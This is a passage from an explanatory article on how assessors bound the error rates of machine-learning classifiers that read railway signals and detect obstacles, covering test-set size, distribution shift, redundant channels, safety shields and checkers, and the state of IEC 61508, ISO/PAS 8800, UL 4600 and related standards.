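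Collecting more data eventually provides enough rare cases, but slowly. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours. Bounding the miss rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent encounters with no misses, or 30 million hours of operation. A thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need six years. Testing more images of the dangerous class reduces the number of labels needed, but the real encounters still take as long to collect.

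More data from the same place doesn't help when conditions change, which researchers call distribution shift. The Kentucky registry had first used a classifier trained in Seattle, where its accuracy was 98.6%. In Kentucky it wrongly flagged 18.3% of non-reportable reports and missed 1.0% of reportable ones, compared with 9.7% and 0.3% for the classifier trained locally. Larson and Leach found that image-only document classifiers lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources. This may be partly because models had learned to use identification codes stamped on the pages. When the researchers removed the codes, a leading model lost 11 points.

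Suppose 1% of the stop signals in service will be covered in snow, and the test set has no snow-covered signals. The classifier might miss all of them, so the upper bound on its miss rate can't fall below 1%, even after a billion tests in clear weather. Testing it on 300 snowy images without a miss would reduce snow's contribution to the bound from 1% to about 0.01%. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) makes the same point with a classifier for pictures of clothing. Under the paper's stated assumptions, engineers needed labels for rotated pictures to learn the error rate on pictures rotated by 20 degrees, however many labels they had for upright ones.

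Reweighting can't correct for conditions missing from the test set. If a railway introduces a signal on which the same lights mean something else, the old labels are wrong for that signal, and adding more of them makes the problem worse.

### Using the same test set again

Engineers who keep tuning a classifier on one test set may make changes that help only on those images. The Kentucky researchers chose among three ways of weighting errors by using the same held-out reports that they used for the final results. With only three candidates and over 400,000 reports, this can hardly have inflated the results much.

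Heavy reuse of a test set can also do less damage than expected. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible, and found that existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the old images for years, but Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Classifiers that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. That is reassuring for ranking classifiers, but if a safety limit allows an error rate of only 0.1%, even a one-point drop in accuracy would be far too large.

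A new test set eliminates the problem of reuse, but on a railway it could take years to collect. An independent assessor can make the old one last longer by keeping it secret and telling the engineers only whether each version passed. If the engineers stop at the first pass, then before each new attempt they have learned from the test set only that every earlier version failed, so the test images can't influence how they change the next one. They can then divide the 5% chance of error by the number of attempts allowed, as for variants chosen in advance. This guarantee no longer holds if the assessor also shows them the images that the classifier missed.

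## What do assessors do when the error probability cannot be bounded tightly enough?

An error-free test on 30,000 stop signals is feasible, but some hourly limits would require 100,000 times as many. Braband and Schäbe name two options for when test results cannot show that a classifier is safe enough. The railway can use the classifier only where its errors cannot hurt anyone, or it can have a simpler system, certified to the required SIL, check every dangerous decision and block it if necessary.

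### Leaving safety to something else

A classifier that reads railway signals might only display its answer to the driver, who remains responsible. A risk analysis then has to confirm that the classifier's errors are harmless, which depends on the driver continuing to look at the signals. Suppose a driver alone misses one stop signal in 100,000 and the classifier misses one in 200. If the driver comes to trust the display and stops looking, the train will pass 500 times as many stop signals as before. An assessor therefore needs evidence of how drivers behave after months of using the display, which tests on images cannot provide.

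Assessors can rely on an independent checker for safety, so that ideally nobody needs to bound the classifier's error probability. On some lines, trackside transmitters send each signal's state to the train, and a conventional unit on board could brake whenever the classifier classifies a stop signal as "go". But a train with such equipment hardly needs a classifier to read signals. For obstacles, the checker could be a laser scanner with a fixed rule, such as braking for anything above a certain size on the track. That rule is simple enough to certify, but the train would stop for harmless objects and might not stop for a person lying between the rails.

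When the checker catches only some of the dangerous decisions, assessors also have to bound how often it fails. If the classifier misses 0.5% of stop signals and the limit is 0.01%, the checker has to catch 98% of the misses. To show this by counting, they need about 150 misses, and the checker has to catch every one. The classifier produces 150 misses in about 30,000 stop signals, and an error-free test of the whole system on that many signals would have established the limit directly. A checker therefore reduces testing only if engineers can prove from its design that it catches the dangerous decisions.

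### Waiting for an operating record

Engineers sometimes accept a conventional system as "proven in use" because it has run for long enough without a dangerous failure. Braband and Schäbe give minimums of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say that such totals are hard to accumulate. By the rule of three, 3 million hours put the failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 range, but 300 million hours put it below 10⁻⁸, only the lenient end of SIL 4. The lenient end of SIL 1 would require 300,000 hours.

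A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year takes six years to reach 3 million hours and 600 years to reach 300 million. Retraining the classifier restarts the count, because the new version may fail on different inputs. While the hours accumulate, someone, usually a driver, has to keep the trains safe.

Hours are a poor measure of experience with rare events. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, 3 million hours include only about 300 obstacles, and a detector that found all of them could still miss 1% of obstacles in the long run. Its hourly failure rate is low mainly because obstacles are rare, so the record is weak evidence about how it would perform on a line where people cross the track every day. The failure count is also accurate only if the railway notices every failure. If the classifier mistakes a "stop" signal for "go" and the track ahead is empty, the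 train continues safely, and the hour counts as failure-free unless somebody checks the classifier's output against the actual signal.

### Six channels that must all miss

Redundancy could achieve much lower failure rates with existing classifiers. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculate an example for driverless freight trains, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. They consider speeds only up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure probabilities for faster trains.

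The train has three camera modules with two channels each. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report an empty track. A dangerous failure therefore requires either that all six channels miss the obstacle or that the equipment comparing their outputs is faulty, though such faults hardly affect the result.

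Each channel is assumed to miss 4% of obstacles, and the train to meet an obstacle or receive badly degraded images twice a day. If the channels fail independently, the calculation is:

one module misses: 0.04² = 0.0016

all three modules miss: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

dangerous failures per hour: 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), over 1,000 times the limit.

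Suppose a small share of each channel's misses are common failures, in which all six channels miss the same obstacle for the same reason. The probability that all six miss is then at least that share times 0.04, the probability that a single channel misses.

| Share of misses common to all channels | All six channels miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
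| 0.003% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system meets its limit only if at most one miss in about 33,000 is shared by all channels. For redundant hardware, engineers often assume that 1% to 10% of failures are shared. At 1%, the failure rate would be over 300 times the limit, and adding more modules would not lower it.

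Channels can also fail together without sharing any fault, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose 5% of obstacles are people in dark clothing at dusk, and each channel misses 61% of them and 1% of everything else, which again makes 4% overall. Even if the channels fail independently on any given obstacle, all six miss a person in dark clothing with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5%. Counting every type of obstacle, all six channels fail together on 0.26% of them. That gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, about 2,000 times the limit.

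The misses that remain are also more serious on average. In this example, people in dark clothing account for 76% of a single channel's misses but practically all of those that get past six channels. If the other obstacles are mostly branches, redundancy reduces the number of misses far more than it reduces the harm.

Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. They found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

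Gleirscher and colleagues use both design and testing to support the assumption that the channels are independent. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. In fog or snow, at least one channel should detect that its images are blank or full of noise and stop the train. To compare the two programs in a module, the engineers identify which pixels led each program to its answer, then test whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent with a chi-squared test. If they are not, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure.

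However, the pixel test is weak evidence about errors. Two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a person who barely stands out from the background. Counting how often the channels miss the same obstacle would be more convincing. But to show that all six miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million, the engineers would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. A train that meets two obstacles a day would take over 3,000 years to meet that many.

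Redundancy also multiplies false alarms, since any one of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel raises a false alarm on 1% of empty scenes, independently of the others, the train will brake in nearly 6% of them. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for such trains, so an assessor has to treat these stops as a safety problem.

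### A shield and a checker in a shunting yard

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested two safeguards on a neural network that reads signals. The network controlled a train in a simulated shunting yard, using real images from videos of the track.

The first safeguard, a safety shield, has a map of the signals. It ignores any signal the network reports elsewhere, and stops the train if the network reports no signal where the map shows one. The second, a certificate checker, uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as the right outlines, in the part of the image where the network found a signal. It rejects the detection if it does not find them.

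Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations with each combination. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, with checker ignoring stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |

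Without safeguards, the train never got into a dangerous situation, because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist and the train halted almost immediately. With the shield, the train went much farther, but 17% of the runs ended in a dangerous situation. Adding the checker raised that share to 37%.

The checker eliminated all false detections but also rejected many correct ones. Gruteser and colleagues traced some of the dangerous runs to signals that had first allowed the train to proceed and then changed back to "stop". The network had already read the signal correctly once, so the shield no longer intervened. If the checker then rejected the correct reading of "stop", the train ran past the signal.

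Braband and Schäbe's second option requires a checker that blocks dangerous decisions. Discarding a correctly detected stop signal does the opposite, because it turns a correct answer into a miss. When the checker left stop signals alone, the result was about as good as with the shield only, and the remaining 2.4-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. The safest arrangement would be a checker that can change "go" to "stop" but never "stop" to "go", although it would leave false stop signals in place.

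In the simulation, a signal or another part of the yard changed in a quarter of all steps, probably much more often than in practice, so the 17% does not estimate how often a real train would be in danger. The comparison still shows that two safeguards can interact in a way that testing each one separately would not reveal.

### One per cent for a driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn, in which Siemens took part, tried to connect machine learning engineers' measurements with railway safety requirements. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, describes the problem as the lack of a generally accepted method for showing that AI fulfils a SIL.

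The project's overall aim was a train that is as safe as one with a driver. Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, it set a limit per obstacle instead of per hour, and allowed the system to fail on 1% of them. This translates directly into a standard measure:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall

The limit is a miss rate of 1%. Assessors can show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below this limit if the system makes no errors on about 300 independent test scenarios. The looser limit therefore does more to make the assessment feasible than any of the statistical methods.

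It is harder to say whether 1% is the right figure. According to Thomas and Conrad, it is based on a risk analysis that rated automated driving functions at SIL 1, or up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases, and on other considerations. They report that the results of such analyses partly differ. Comparing the system with a driver does not settle the question either. Simply assuming that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to a rather strict requirement, but a study of accidents found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which would justify a much looser one.

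To use the formula, assessors must also decide what counts as a detection. Zeller says hits and misses have to follow from the definition of the safety function, so a detection that comes too late to prevent the harm should count as a miss.

A single recall figure can also hide the most serious errors. The project's two safety objectives were to protect passengers from collisions with heavy obstacles and to protect people on the track. Suppose a test has 900 heavy obstacles and 100 people, and the system misses ten people and nothing else. Its recall is 99%, which meets the target, but it has missed one person in ten. Applying the limit to each objective separately would prevent this without having to set weights.

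Recall covers only part of the safety argument. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a list of 22 concerns, such as wrong labels and unreliability in unusual cases. Engineers break each concern down into specific goals, set a requirement they can check, and choose a measurement for it. Many of these measurements need a threshold, but it is often unclear how much a given result affects the train's safety. Zeller and Schnitzer therefore leave the threshold to the judgement of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.

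They found suitable methods for most of the 22 concerns but could not demonstrate that they had dealt with four: differences between synthetic and real images, unusual cases, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. The project had not worked on uncertainty and had not yet applied the available methods for detecting changes in the data. The gap on unusual cases is more serious than one item in a list of 22 would suggest, because rare, serious errors are especially likely to arise in such cases.

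The project also relied on redundant detectors, monitoring in service, a controlled development process and checks of why the network gives its answers. In one check, the concepts of a person and a vehicle on the rails had equal influence on the answer "obstacle", which Zeller takes as a sign that the network was responding to something the two scenes had in common. Zeller expects the different kinds of evidence to compensate for each other's weaknesses. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much monitoring it takes to make up for, say, a miss rate of 2% instead of 1%.

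### What the standards require in late 2026

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard, on which many industries base their own. Its current edition, from 2010, lists AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe point out that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, and argue that a system whose main function uses AI is a different case. A third edition is nearly finished. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

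The new edition sorts AI software into three classes. Roughly, engineers can assess class I with existing safety methods and class II with additional ones, while no adequate methods are known for class III. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard will apply to class I, and to class II together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope mentions SILs only for the hardware that runs the software. A developer of a signal reader will therefore have to argue that it belongs to class II by showing that adequate methods exist for assessing it.

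IEC's 2025 voting draft keeps the tables of failure limits for each SIL and deals with AI mainly by referring to outside guidance. Other parts of the new edition contain requirements on common failures and a revised annex on systems proven in use.

Outside guidance is still incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it advises but sets no requirements. TS 22440 is meant to build on it, but the part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

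The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the second of which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers divide the safety requirements of a vehicle function among its parts, including the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what they should use to work out the detailed requirements, including safety analyses, weaknesses discovered in operation and a definition of the possible inputs. But Zeller and Schnitzer note that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet, so the developer has to choose and justify a permitted error rate.

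UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a structured argument that the product is safe. Braband and Schäbe wrote that the 2019 draft explains what to argue but not how. Gleirscher and colleagues found no quantitative requirements for safety integrity levels in the 2020 edition. They nevertheless recommend the standard for their freight trains, because the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, whereas UL 4600 allows the argument to include errors that remain after imperfect training.

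The 2023 railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. Thomas and Conrad explain that the standard's usual tests are of little help with neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of the source code, but a single random image can run most of a neural network's code.

In the French guidance, EPSF comes closest to asking for an error bound. Besides a maximum probability for each hazardous error, it wants developers to demonstrate each output's accuracy within a defined scope of use, including conditions such as speed, light and weather, and to monitor whether that accuracy lasts. Learning must stop before the system enters service, and a recorder must store the input data so that investigators can replay an incident. However, the note is a working group's contribution to a debate, not a binding rule, and it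 gives no method for calculating the bound.

None of these documents prescribes weights for classification errors. Severity matters in the hazard analysis, which sets a limit for each hazard. A railway that wants a missed signal at a junction to count for more than one on a siding has to define the two as separate hazards, each with its own limit.
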